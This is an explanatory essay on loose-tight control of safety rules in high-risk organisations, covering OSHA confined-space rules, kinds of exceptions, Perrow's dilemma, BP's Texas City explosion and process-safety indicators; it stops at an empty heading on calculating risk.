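# Loose-tight control of safety rules in high-risk organisations

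## What loose-tight control is

Loose-tight control is a way of managing work in which an organisation fixes the result, the limits and who answers for them, but leaves the people doing the work some freedom over the method. The name comes from business writing of the 1980s. Refineries, air forces and their regulators have built such arrangements, mostly without using the name. The people who write their safety rules cannot foresee every case, and a worker who guesses wrong in an unforeseen case can kill someone. The arrangement therefore depends on a process for exceptions, which are authorised departures from a rule. Someone must decide who may depart from a rule, on what evidence, for how long and at whose risk.

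### One rule written three ways

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule *§ 1910.146* (2018) covers work in confined spaces such as tanks, silos and pits, including entering a tank that may hold toxic gas. It contains examples of all three ways of writing a safety rule.

- An outcome rule states the result and leaves the method open. In OSHA's version, there may be no hazardous atmosphere in the space while any employee is inside. "Hazardous" has numbers behind it, among them oxygen below 19.5 or above 23.5 per cent, and flammable gas above a tenth of the lowest concentration that will burn.
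- A process rule states how to reach a decision. The employer must identify and evaluate the hazards before anyone enters, then develop procedures for safe entry, including the conditions that count as acceptable.
- An action rule states exactly what to do. Before entry, someone must test the air with a calibrated instrument for oxygen, then for flammable gases, then for toxic contaminants, in that order.

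Under the outcome rule alone, a crew could blow fresh air through the tank, flush it or leave it open for a day, but they would need to know enough to tell whether the method had worked. The process rule still lets them choose a method, but only after they have looked for hazards. The action rule leaves them almost nothing to decide, and a supervisor can check it by watching, but it covers only the hazards its writers thought of. A perfect gas test will not reveal a mixer that nobody has disconnected. When OSHA explained why the rule was necessary, it recorded cases of workers crushed by moving parts inside mixers.

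The three levels come from safety research. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, call outcome rules "goals" and distinguish concrete goals from vague ones. A cap of 200 tons of mercury a year is concrete, while "drive safely" is vague, so people must work out what it means before they can work out how to comply. They also argue that the more a regulator relies on action rules, the more rules it needs and the more cases it meets that the rules don't fit, including some where obeying them is dangerous. Outcome and process rules have fewer exceptions, but companies and inspectors are less sure what counts as compliance. Hale and colleagues present these claims as postulates from earlier work, not as measured results.

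Hale and colleagues argue that somebody always writes the action rule. If neither the regulator nor the company does, the worker makes one up on the spot. The practical question is therefore who should write it, and whether they have the time, competence and authority. Detailed rules from outside can also make a company feel less responsible for the risk. Hale and colleagues describe small firms that wait for the inspector to visit and then ask what to do. But these firms also tend to ask for clear and simple rules, because they do not have time to interpret flexible ones.

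### Where the label comes from

Peters and Waterman (1982) made "simultaneous loose-tight properties" the last of the eight findings in *In Search of Excellence*, their book on successful American companies. The chapter *From Principles of Excellent Organizations to Organizational 'Virtues'* quotes their definition, which combines rigid control of the organisation with an insistence on autonomy and innovation from the rank and file. Peters later called the phrase ugly (*In Search of Autonomy*, 1990) and restated it more plainly. He said managers should insist on a few things, such as quality or an agreed budget, with consequences for missing them, and allow "astonishing freedom" within those bounds. He thought the idea leaned heavily towards autonomy. He also conceded that *In Search of Excellence* had greatly overestimated how well many of its admired firms could adjust.

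That is thin support for a safety system. Peters and Waterman studied companies picked for their commercial success, which is weak evidence about what caused that success. A firm can also make up a missed budget next quarter, but the harm from breaching an oxygen limit may be impossible to undo.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, one of the theorists whom Peters and Waterman credit with shaping their thinking, developed a version better suited to hazardous work. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), his 1987 article "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability" drew on air traffic control and NASA. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, quotes its central argument, which is that an organisation has to centralise first, by training people until they share the same assumptions and premises for decisions.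 When those people later act on their own in separate places, their actions still fit together and nobody needs to watch them. Managers can also coordinate people through rules or hierarchy, but both require a great deal of surveillance and neither prepares people for unprecedented emergencies.

The fieldwork that Reason sets beside this argument comes from a research group at Berkeley, which studied a US Navy aircraft carrier and an air traffic control centre. In routine operations the staff followed written procedures so closely that almost the only decision was which procedure to apply. When some 70 of the carrier's 90 aircraft were flying off on missions, authority moved to whoever had the skill. Senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders and steered lieutenants, and once the rush was over rank took charge again. Reason doubts that it was coincidence that the group's organisations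 were either military or had many key staff with military backgrounds. The discipline came first, and it made the freedom workable. A company that grants the freedom and skips the years of drill has copied only half of the arrangement. (Peters and Waterman had quoted Weick complaining that military metaphors make people overlook organisations that improvise. Some of the best improvisers in this literature turned out to be a warship's crew.)

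Weick's "tight" element also differs from an oxygen limit in that an inspector can check oxygen with a gas meter but cannot observe the premises in someone's head. An organisation that has to show its safety to outsiders therefore cannot replace written limits with shared premises. The premises matter most for decisions that the limits don't cover. *Doing No Harm*, a later work by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, still bases its account of safety culture in health care on "safety-relevant premises".

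Loose-tight control differs from two ideas with similar names. One is loose coupling, which Weick also wrote about and which has its own chapter in his collected papers, *Making Sense of the Organization*. Units are loosely coupled when events in one only weakly affect another, so a plant can have loosely coupled departments and rigid rules in each. The other idea comes from the psychologist Michele Gelfand, who calls a culture tight when its norms are strong and its members tolerate little deviance, and loose when the reverse holds. She places a whole society or group on one scale, whereas loose-tight control makes some things strict and others free within the same organisation.

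### Two views of what a safety rule is

How much freedom an organisation should leave its operators depends partly on what it thinks a rule is. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys reviewed the research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two competing views. In one, rules are fixed limits that experts draw up in advance and managers impose on fallible operators, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, rules are ways of working that skilled operators construct and adjust, and competence is largely the ability to adapt a rule to a situation its writer did not foresee.

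*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) reproduces Hale and Borys's list of each view's strengths and weaknesses. Written rules from above are easy to audit, make the consequences of a breach plain, and give novices something to follow before they have routines of their own. However, operators stop thinking about exceptions, managers treat rule-writing as a job done once, and awkward cases can only be handled by adding more rules. Rules as expert practice cope far better with awkward cases, but much of that practice is unwritten, so a regulator cannot inspect it and a newcomer cannot look it up. An outsider also cannot easily tell an expert's adaptation from a careless shortcut, which is probably the most serious drawback for anyone who has to approve departures from the rules.

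The same researchers applied the two views to a Royal Netherlands Air Force squadron of 55 people. They interviewed twelve members and collected 33 situations in which compliance, safety, productivity and building expertise conflicted. Squadron members had developed their own routine for 22 of these. Some routines were innocuous, such as a master file with shortcuts to all the procedures crews had to carry on their tablets. Twelve of the 22 broke a rule or guideline, and in seven of those cases nobody outside the squadron could see the violation. The researchers rated four routines as reducing the safety risk and four as raising it slightly. They found only one that anyone had tested for new risks.

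These are ratings of stories that people told in interviews, not accident data, and the researchers chose the squadron because they expected to find such ingenuity there. Even so, the split of four better and four worse counts against both extremes. Banning every home-made routine would have removed real improvements, and trusting all of them would have let in risks that nobody had examined. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommend "freedom-in-a-frame", in which operators may knowingly depart from a procedure, explain the departure to peers and supervisors, and go through a debrief afterwards. This is close to loose-tight control.

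Other fieldwork suggests that most workers already mix the two. For *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues spent time with staff in health care, construction and logistics, and saw them combine formal rules with experience and tips from colleagues. Workers facing a heavy lift would ask a colleague for help unless the colleague was busy or some distance away. Hartley and colleagues argue that adapting rules in this way does not necessarily compromise safety. That may be true, but someone who lifts alone because a colleague is busy may also be accepting a risk for convenience, and the study gives no injury figures that would distinguish safe adaptations from risky ones. Hale and Borys (2013), in the second part of their review, also want to combine the two views, using a cycle in which the people who follow the rules help to monitor and change them.

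### Kinds of exception, and who answers for them

Four kinds of exception recur in high-risk work, and the law on tanks contains an example of each. The terms for them are close to those used in UK military aviation, but other bodies use the same words differently.

An alternative means of compliance is a different method, approved because it meets the rule's intent with no added risk. In Britain, *The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997* (1997) set the legal duties, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publishes a code on how to meet them. HSE's *Safe work in confined spaces* (2014) allows other methods. But anyone who is prosecuted and has not followed the code must show that they complied in some other way, or the court will find them at fault, so in effect a court approves the method, and only after it has been used. OSHA approves alternatives in advance.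 An employer may skip most of the entry-permit programme if it can show, with data, that bad air is the only hazard and that continuous ventilation alone keeps the space safe.

A waiver is an exception with an end date, after which the rule applies again. Under *The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997*, HSE may release a person or a type of space from a requirement by written certificate, with conditions and a time limit. HSE must first be satisfied that the exception will not prejudice the health and safety of the people affected. In British law, any such certificate is an exemption, but one with an end date is also a waiver in the sense used here.

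An exemption in the strict sense lasts as long as its stated conditions are met. For example, OSHA lets an employer remove a tank with no atmospheric hazard from the permit regime by reclassifying it. The reclassification has no expiry date and lasts as long as all the tank's other hazards remain eliminated. If a hazard returns, everyone leaves the tank and the employer reassesses it. OSHA treats this as a change of category rather than an exception, but it works the same way.

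An emergency deviation is a departure from a rule that a person makes without prior approval, because there is no time to get it, and justifies afterwards. The British regulations require workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to follow the planned safe system of work when leaving a confined space, except in an emergency. A worker whose gas alarm sounds can therefore get out by any route. The exception applies only to leaving, so it does not cover a colleague who rushes in to help. For rescues, the regulations require arrangements to be in place before anyone enters. They do not require the escaping worker to justify the deviation later, so an organisation that wants to learn from the event has to add that step itself.

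Every one of these decisions involves two roles. The rule owner is the person or body that sets a rule and can change it, which for the American tank rule is OSHA. The risk owner is the named person who accepts the risk of the activity and answers for it. OSHA's nearest equivalent is the entry supervisor, often a foreman or crew chief, who decides whether conditions are acceptable, authorises the entry and ends it if conditions deteriorate. The employer still keeps its own legal duties. A supervisor can refuse entry when the meter shows 20 per cent oxygen but, under the ventilation procedure, cannot allow it at 19 per cent, because accepting a risk does not include the power to change the limit.

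### How much risk may remain

None of these rules eliminates the risk, so someone has to decide how much may remain. British regulators call a risk tolerable when people are prepared to live with it in return for some benefit, as long as someone keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. A tolerable risk is not necessarily negligible. Under the usual test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the duty-holder must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

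The word "grossly" means an employer may have to buy a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a remote camera would spare workers from entering a tank, costs £3,000, and would prevent harm valued at £2,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would reject it, but under ALARP the employer would probably have to buy it, because the cost does not grossly exceed the benefit. The British regulations give no multiple at which the excess becomes gross. They do apply the test to the decision to enter a confined space. Nobody may enter one to work if it is reasonably practicable to do the job without entry, and HSE's *Legislation* page gives working from the outside as its example.

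ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a vague outcome rule, which makes exceptions to it harder to define. A meter reading of 19 per cent oxygen shows that a crew has crossed OSHA's limit. ALARP sets no such limit, so the person asking to depart from it and the person judging the request must first agree on what it required in that tank.

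## Choosing which rules are fixed and which allow other methods

A chemical plant may have hundreds of safety rules, and its managers must decide for each one whether workers who know another way to do the job may use it. It would be dangerous to fix either all of the rules or none of them.

### Six tests for a rule

Six questions help organisations decide which rules should be fixed and which should allow other methods. They come from different parts of safety research, and there is no tested formula for weighing them against each other.

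- Can the harm be undone? People learn a new method partly by getting it wrong. That is acceptable if a mistake spoils a batch, but not if it kills someone.
- Does feedback arrive before the harm? A worker can safely choose a method only if they can see it failing in time to switch to another. The warning also has to reach the person who is choosing.
- Do other people rely on the action being predictable? A train driver who improvises may be right about his own train and wrong about the one coming the other way.
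- Can anyone measure the outcome? An organisation that leaves the method open has to check the result instead. If it cannot measure the result, it has to check the method, or how people chose it.
- How varied are the situations? A detailed instruction suits a job that is the same every time. The more the cases differ, the more often the instruction will be wrong.
- How competent are the people? Workers need enough knowledge to use the freedom, and some don't want it.

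One answer can outweigh the others, so the answers cannot simply be added into a score. If harm would be irreversible and come without warning, that is usually reason enough to fix a rule, even if situations vary somewhat, because a worker who chooses badly cannot correct the mistake. If situations vary so much that no single method would be safe, a process rule is often the best that the rule owner can write. A fixed rule may still have exceptions, but someone other than the person doing the job must approve them.

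### Perrow's dilemma

Some systems face varied situations, which is a reason to give units local freedom, but their units also depend on one another, which is a reason for central control. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who worked on the investigation of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, based a general theory of accidents on this conflict.

Perrow described systems by two properties. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways its designers did not expect, and tightly coupled when a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. In *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies* (The Montreal Review), he recalls concluding that a small local failure can occasionally bring down a whole system with both properties.

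In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling call for different kinds of organisation. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and respond because nobody at headquarters can predict the interactions. In a tightly coupled system, control has to be central because the steps must happen in a set order with no slack for experiments. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled face a dilemma, because Perrow thought that no organisation could provide this freedom and central control at once. The chart in his *Accidents, Normal* puts nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in this group. Dams are tightly coupled but simple, and universities are complex but loosely coupled, so neither faces the dilemma.

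The reply came from the Berkeley researchers who studied US aircraft carriers and called such places high-reliability organisations. *The Safety Leadership Paradox* (Cowley and Denyer, 2016) describes how, over three years, researchers from several disciplines joined a nuclear-powered carrier for five to ten days at a time and rotated through its activities so that each saw everything. Besides the shift of authority to skilled people at busy times, they found that crew members trained for several jobs and that teams decided among themselves who would do what. If a crew can switch between centralised and decentralised control from one hour to the next, Perrow's two requirements are compatible.

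Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), object that front-line staff may know their own equipment very well and still not see the rest of the system. Researchers often cite the fact that even the lowest-ranking seaman on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that the seaman can send an aircraft round again but cannot order one to land, and that going round is nearly always safe because a carrier usually has little traffic near it. It is less safe at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off a landing and come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Those pilots were right to avoid the danger they could see, but had no way of knowing about the other aircraft.

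They also doubt that the carriers were ever in Perrow's difficult group. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. Engineers would call both systems loosely coupled. If so, the crews did not face Perrow's dilemma and therefore had not solved it.

None of the three sides has evidence that would settle this. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement, and he conceded that he might have inferred their coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. The chart also predicts poorly. Leveson and colleagues note that commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which is low on the chart, has always been dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as a low-placed industry with many accidents, but Perrow's chart has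 them near the top. The Berkeley group picked organisations for their good safety records and had no comparison group that worked the same way and had accidents. It could therefore show that discipline and discretion can coexist, but not that the combination caused the safety. Leveson and colleagues argue mainly from engineering principles and examples. They say operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and frequently caused them, but they give no count. They add that people can usually tell the two apart only in hindsight.

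The carrier example is still useful for sorting rules. An organisation can give everyone freedom to move towards a safe state, provided the move creates no hazard elsewhere, and keep tight control over the move back. It may also be able to weaken the dilemma by changing the equipment. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposed splitting dangerous systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepted that this would be less efficient. Once a unit no longer affects its neighbours, its operators can safely have more discretion.

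### Grote's case for process rules

Perrow's dilemma assumes that a rule either dictates the action or leaves people alone. Gudela Grote, an organisational psychologist at ETH Zurich, argues that process rules offer a middle course, because they guide a decision without making it. In her chapter of *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, edited by Le Coze and Journé (2024), she matches the kind of rule to the amount of uncertainty:

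- If there is little or no doubt about the right action, use an action rule.
- If the doubt is limited, use an action rule with some built-in latitude, such as "if needed".
- If several actions could be right and the worker must choose as information comes in, use a process rule.
- If there is a great deal of doubt and no way to reduce it beforehand, use an outcome rule that at least sets priorities and bounds.

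She adds that the people who use the freedom need training for it and should help write the rules, because people resent restrictions less when they have chosen them.

Her group's main field study shows that real rules can differ greatly from this scheme. In *Coordination in high-risk organizations*, Grote, Weichbrodt and colleagues (2008) had two raters code 221 rules from a railway company by type, whether they left any latitude, and whether they included a reason. The raters agreed closely. The researchers also watched the work, read incident reports and interviewed five executives, two signallers, two shunters (workers who couple and move wagons) and a train driver.

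Action rules made up 79 per cent of the shunting rules and 87 per cent of the rules on moving trains. However, 71 per cent of the shunting rules left some latitude, against 39 per cent of those on moving trains. This was nearly the opposite of what suited the staff. Signallers and drivers were well qualified and were already stretching their detailed rules to cope with unusual situations. Shunters had less training and were reluctant to take responsibility for the choices their rules left open. The rule-makers told the researchers that shunting happens in too many different places for detailed rules to fit. The variety of situations was a reason to allow latitude, but the shunters' level of competence was a reason to limit it. The company was working on better training, which would let it keep the latitude. Grote and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that rule-makers may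 pay less attention to shunting because it endangers workers and not passengers.

The regulator had recently rewritten the rules on train departure, increasing the share of process rules from 5 to 28 per cent. The researchers welcomed this but warned against simply giving signallers more scope, because some incident reports suggested that signallers were already handling problems in ways that left other staff with too little information or time. Even a competent signaller's freedom to choose a method may therefore put the driver at risk.

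An earlier study by Grote's group compared cockpit crews with anaesthesia teams. The cockpit crews had more rules, and a larger share of them were action rules and a smaller share process rules, which seems reasonable because a patient is less predictable than an aircraft. The anaesthetists relied more on unspoken coordination than the pilots did, although the researchers had expected teams with fewer written rules to talk more. Among the cockpit crews, those that coordinated more explicitly performed better. So teams with detailed procedures still need to check that everyone understands the situation in the same way.

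Very few rules in any of these settings gave a reason. This matters for loose-tight control because a worker who doesn't know a rule's purpose cannot judge whether another method would achieve it. Grote and colleagues cite an analysis of the notes that one airline pilot wrote in his emergency handbook. Almost 40 per cent of the notes explained why a procedure was the way it was.

The case for process rules is plausible, but it is based on matching the text of rules to descriptions of work. The railway study did not compare accident rates under different kinds of rule, and it cautions that its sample may not represent the company's whole rule book. Grote's scheme also uses only uncertainty and competence as criteria. Taken literally, it would allow the most freedom in the least understood situations, including some where a mistake cannot be undone, so it has to be used together with the tests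 for reversibility and early warning.

### Hopkins's case for definite rules

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University who has studied many industrial disasters, argues in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2010) that managing risk and following rules are complementary. But he finds that general instructions to manage risk give very little guidance to whoever makes the final decision. An operator told to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" still does not know whether to open a valve. Hopkins argues that somebody with more time and knowledge should analyse the risk and write a rule that the operator can follow. He applies this to investment and design decisions too, though he admits that this is more controversial.

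One of Hopkins's main examples is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people in temporary wooden offices known as trailers. In his 2008 book on the disaster, he partly blamed the refinery for relying too much on risk judgement and too little on compliance to manage safety. Webb (2009) disputes this in *Prescription* by closely examining how one trailer came to stand less than 150 feet (46 metres) from the unit that exploded.

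Eight people, none of them from that unit, had met to approve the site. Their checklist told them to carry out a separate explosion analysis for any trailer within 350 feet (107 metres) of a process unit. The engineer in charge had taken a two-day course on such reviews but had no specific training in siting trailers, and he mistook another form for the required analysis. The group worried instead about forklift trucks, and recommended that the refinery consider closing a road. Nobody told the group that the unit's venting system had had eight serious incidents in the previous ten years.

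Hopkins's side sees this as a definite rule that nobody enforced. Webb answers that the rule itself was bad. If the engineer had ordered the analysis, its method would have predicted no deaths at that spot, where 11 of the 22 people in the trailer died. Webb estimates that five or six of them would probably still have died if the trailer had stood 350 feet away. He thinks the group's real mistake was aiming to complete the procedure rather than to control the danger, and he expects more prescription to encourage that mistake.

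The facts fit Hopkins's general argument better than Webb allows. The 350-foot figure triggered a further assessment, not a ban, so the refinery was relying on a process rule carried out by people who did not know enough to use it. They would have needed much less knowledge to follow a flat prohibition at a large enough distance. But Webb is right that a definite rule depends on choosing the right number. Workers were injured in trailers up to 479 feet away, and a rule-maker who sets a bad figure repeats the error at every site. Choosing between fixed and flexible rules therefore partly means deciding whether to rely on the competence of the rule owner or the local team, and at Texas City both fell short.

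### Short lists of life-saving rules

Many companies single out a few rules that nobody may break and call them "life-saving", "cardinal" or "golden" rules. Williamsen's examples in *Cardinal rules influencing noncompliance* include locking out machinery before maintenance, controlling confined-space work and using fall protection on raised platforms. These rules do well on the tests because a mistake can be fatal, there may be no warning, and the right precaution is much the same each time. A short list is also easy to remember and shows supervisors which rules are not negotiable.

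Williamsen, a safety consultant, believes such rules make people less tolerant of risk, but he offers no accident figures to support this. The lists also tend to cover dangers that one worker can see and control. A worker can clip on a harness, but cannot tell that a relief system three units away is too small. The Texas City group made the error of focusing on visible dangers when it discussed forklifts beside a unit that could explode. Hopkins describes another case in a paper summarised in Futuremedia's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*. Senior managers visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig hours before it exploded in 2010, and concentrated on slips, trips and falls. A company that uses a life-saving list needs a separate set of fixed limits for hazards that can destroy the whole plant, and managers and engineers should be accountable for those limits.

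Organisations should also leave a rule off the fixed list if workers sometimes cannot follow it. Otherwise, supervisors will have to punish workers for violations they could not avoid or ignore those violations, and once supervisors ignore violations of one "unbreakable" rule, the others lose authority.

### What plant staff notice about incidents

In *Perceptions of Process safety*, Cowley, Denyer and Kutsch (2019) interviewed 55 people who work with such hazards, at three oil, gas and petrochemical sites belonging to one multinational company, and asked what they thought made the difference. Each person chose six events they knew: two accidents with serious consequences, two near misses in which something escaped but did little damage, and two "potential incidents", in which someone found a weakness before anything escaped.

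The interviewer then laid out three events at a time and asked how two of them were alike and different from the third. The interviewee described the difference, such as "production prioritised over safety" and its opposite, and scored all six events on that scale from 1 to 4. This technique, called the repertory grid, draws out people's own categories rather than the researcher's. After discarding some data, the researchers had 51 usable grids and sorted the answers into 19 categories.

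Interviewees considered compliance with rules and vigilance important for all three kinds of event. They associated work pressure and deference to hierarchy with accidents and near misses but not with the weaknesses caught in time. They associated understanding of risk more with the weaknesses caught in time. Cowley and colleagues conclude that plants need both rule-following and adaptation, which fits the results. In their abstract, they also rank organisational learning and understanding of risk as stronger influences on safety than compliance. The detailed rankings do not support this ranking well. For the weaknesses caught in time, compliance came second and understanding of risk fifth. Organisational learning was prominent only at the European offshore site, where eight of the nine interviews were with managers.

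The study is good evidence of how staff explain events to themselves, but it cannot show what lowers accident rates. The interviewees chose the events and already knew how each had ended, and people who know that an event ended badly tend to remember the pressure they were under. The offshore site had the best safety record, but it was also the oldest and had about a tenth as many staff as either of the others, so its culture is only one possible explanation.

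### Sorting six rules at an invented plant

Suppose a plant makes resins in two large reactors. Its managers take six of its rules and apply the tests.

| Task | Can the harm be undone? | Warning in time? | Do others rely on it? | Can anyone measure the outcome? | Do cases vary? | Are staff competent? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a pump for repair | No | No | Yes | Partly | Little | Mixed | Fixed action rule |
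| Placing temporary offices | No | No | Little | No | Somewhat | Not on explosions | Fixed minimum distance |
| Cleaning a mixing vessel between products | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outcome rule, free method |
| Stopping a tanker delivery | Yes | Sometimes | Little | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Anyone may stop, only a supervisor may restart |
| Handing over a shift | Not always | Often late | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Process rule |
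| Responding to an overheating reactor | No | Minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Split into parts |

The rules for the pump and the offices should clearly stay fixed, although an explosion specialist should set the distance for the offices. The rule for vessel cleaning can just as clearly allow other methods, because a laboratory sample shows whether any residue remains, and the crew can clean the vessel again if it does. They may choose any method that does not involve climbing inside, where the confined-space rules apply.

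For the tanker, a needless stop wastes an hour, while a needless restart could cause a spill, so the two decisions get different rules. Managers also have to show through their actions that they mean these rules. H2tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated* describes a real facility whose written procedures let operators shut down without anyone's approval. One operator knew this but still did not shut down, and the explosion injured people. The report on the case attributes this to managers who failed to support that authority and investigations that undermined it.

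Nobody can measure directly whether a shift handover has worked, and the information the operators need to pass on differs every night. The handover rule therefore requires the two operators to read the log together, walk round the unit and go through the open work permits, but does not prescribe what they say to each other.

The overheating reactor is the hard case, a small-scale example of Perrow's dilemma that no single rule resolves. Local discretion makes sense because each resin recipe behaves differently and the operator has only minutes. However, the two reactors share a cooling-water main. If the operator of one opens the cooling valve fully, the other may overheat, and the operator cannot see its temperature.

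The managers can set a different rule for each part of the response. The operator must stop feeding chemicals into the reactor at once, without asking, because engineers have checked that this is safe for every recipe and does not affect the other reactor. Before taking extra cooling water, the operator must call the control room, where the shift supervisor can see both reactors' temperatures and decides how to share the supply. If the reactor reaches a set temperature, an automatic system floods it with a chemical that stops the reaction, and nobody on the shift may raise that setting. The plant could also install a second cooling main so that each operator could safely control the cooling without calling anyone.

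## Controlling outcomes when accidents are rare

An outcome rule works only if someone can tell whether people are meeting it. The crew at the invented resin plant can test a cleaned vessel for residue and clean it again if it fails. Nobody can check "no reactor may explode" in the same way. Almost every plant meets that rule almost every year, including plants that will soon have an explosion, so an organisation cannot use its record of explosions to guide its decisions about safety.

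### How little a clean record proves

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high an accident rate could be when no accidents have occurred. Suppose a plant has taken *n* tanker deliveries without an accident, and each delivery independently carries the same unknown chance of one, *p*. The probability of *n* accident-free deliveries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate consistent with the record is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after 1,000 deliveries without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as three accidents per thousand deliveries.

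For severe accidents, the required record is impractically long. To show with the same confidence that a reactor explodes less than once in 10,000 years, a company would need 30,000 reactor-years without an explosion. With ten reactors, that would take 3,000 years.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a plant is safe. A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year has a 98 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without one, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has an 82 per cent chance. In practice the record is even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because they assume that conditions stay the same, while real plants corrode and lose experienced staff. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up under the former US Secretary of State James Baker after the Texas City explosion, warned that people can become complacent and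 "forget to be afraid" as time passes without an accident.

### The injury rate at Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery had a safety figure that changed often enough to follow, but it didn't measure the risk of an explosion. This was the recordable injury rate, which mostly reflects falls, vehicle accidents and other harm to one person at a time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's inquiry report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that the refinery's rate before the explosion was one-third of the industry average. Meanwhile, the refinery was getting worse at process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Leaks and other releases from its pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

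Managers had good reason to watch the injury rate. Half of the site's bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure in the bonus plan was the injury rate, which leaves out deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and BP increased the site's bonuses anyway. Senior executives considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved. The refinery also tracked the share of process-safety tasks it closed on time, which fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible said the decline had followed the measure's removal from the bonus formula.

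Many people at the site knew something was wrong. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophes. Baker's panel largely agreed, saying in a statement quoted by CBS News that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

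BP's management fits the label "loose-tight control" fairly well, though the company did not describe it that way. BP gave the leaders of its business units real freedom in how they ran their operations, but held them strictly to results through performance contracts. The results it chose revealed little about the risk of an explosion. OSHA made a related mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the explosion, its federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspection at any oil refinery.

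### Counting smaller failures

When accidents are rare, an organisation can instead count precursors, the smaller failures that tend to come before a disaster. Safety managers usually divide these measures into "leading" indicators, which should give warning before harm, and "lagging" indicators, which record it afterwards. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, shows that both Baker's panel and a British guide from HSE used these terms inconsistently, and he argues that the distinction hardly matters. An indicator has to concern the right hazard and count events that happen often enough to give a rate. A death rate can therefore guide a national regulator but be useless at a single site that goes years without a death. Texas City had 607 escapes a year, or about 50 a month, which was plenty to show a trend.

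The industry has since adopted measures of this kind. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, published *Process Safety Metrics* partly in response to the two Texas City inquiries. The guide sets out several levels of indicator that companies can use to compare themselves with one another. An American standard followed in 2010. It has four tiers, of which the top two suit public reporting and the lower two are for use inside a plant, according to the Chemical Safety Board's review *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

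It is hard to say whether this has made refineries safer. Malewitz, Olsen and Collette found in *10 years ago, a fiery blast killed 15 refinery workers* that deaths in the industry had barely slowed in the decade after the explosion, although no single accident had been as bad. But by Hopkins's own argument, deaths mostly reflect personal hazards, so they are a poor measure of whether the risk of explosion has changed.

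Precursor counts mislead mainly because they depend on people reporting the events. The same business plan that predicted a death at Texas City also listed, as a key risk, that people at the site were not reporting every incident for fear of the consequences. BP had no database record of three of the eight earlier incidents in the unit's venting system, and it had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. If a company pays managers for a falling count, it may get less reporting rather than fewer incidents.

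Instrument counts are harder to suppress. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over five years, the liquid in the tower that eventually overflowed had risen above the range of its gauge. The control computers had recorded this, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that no manager had reviewed the data.

Some warnings happen only once, so they can't form a useful statistic. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which also had an excellent injury record, part of the plant became abnormally cold. Hopkins argues that managers should have treated this as a warning. An organisation that only monitors trends would miss an event like that, so it also needs people who investigate unusual events.

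### Testing the barriers

A plant can also test its barriers, meaning the alarms, valves and procedures that stop a small failure becoming a disaster. Hopkins separates three measures that companies often run together:

- the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule
- the share of alarms that fail when tested
- the number of alarms that fail in real use.

The first measures only how much of the scheduled testing is done. A plant could score 100 per cent while half its alarms were broken, or fall behind schedule even though every alarm worked. Hopkins notes that all the Baker panel's examples of routine monitoring were of this kind.

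The rule of three applies to these tests too, but here the required numbers are achievable. If a plant tests 40 alarms and all of them work, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. After 300 tests without a failure, that upper limit falls to 1 per cent, and a large plant could run that many tests in a year.

A test shows only that a barrier worked on that day and under test conditions. Testing barriers one at a time can also miss a fault that disables several at once. During the start-up at Texas City, the level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and the separate high-level alarm did not sound.

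### Calculating the risk

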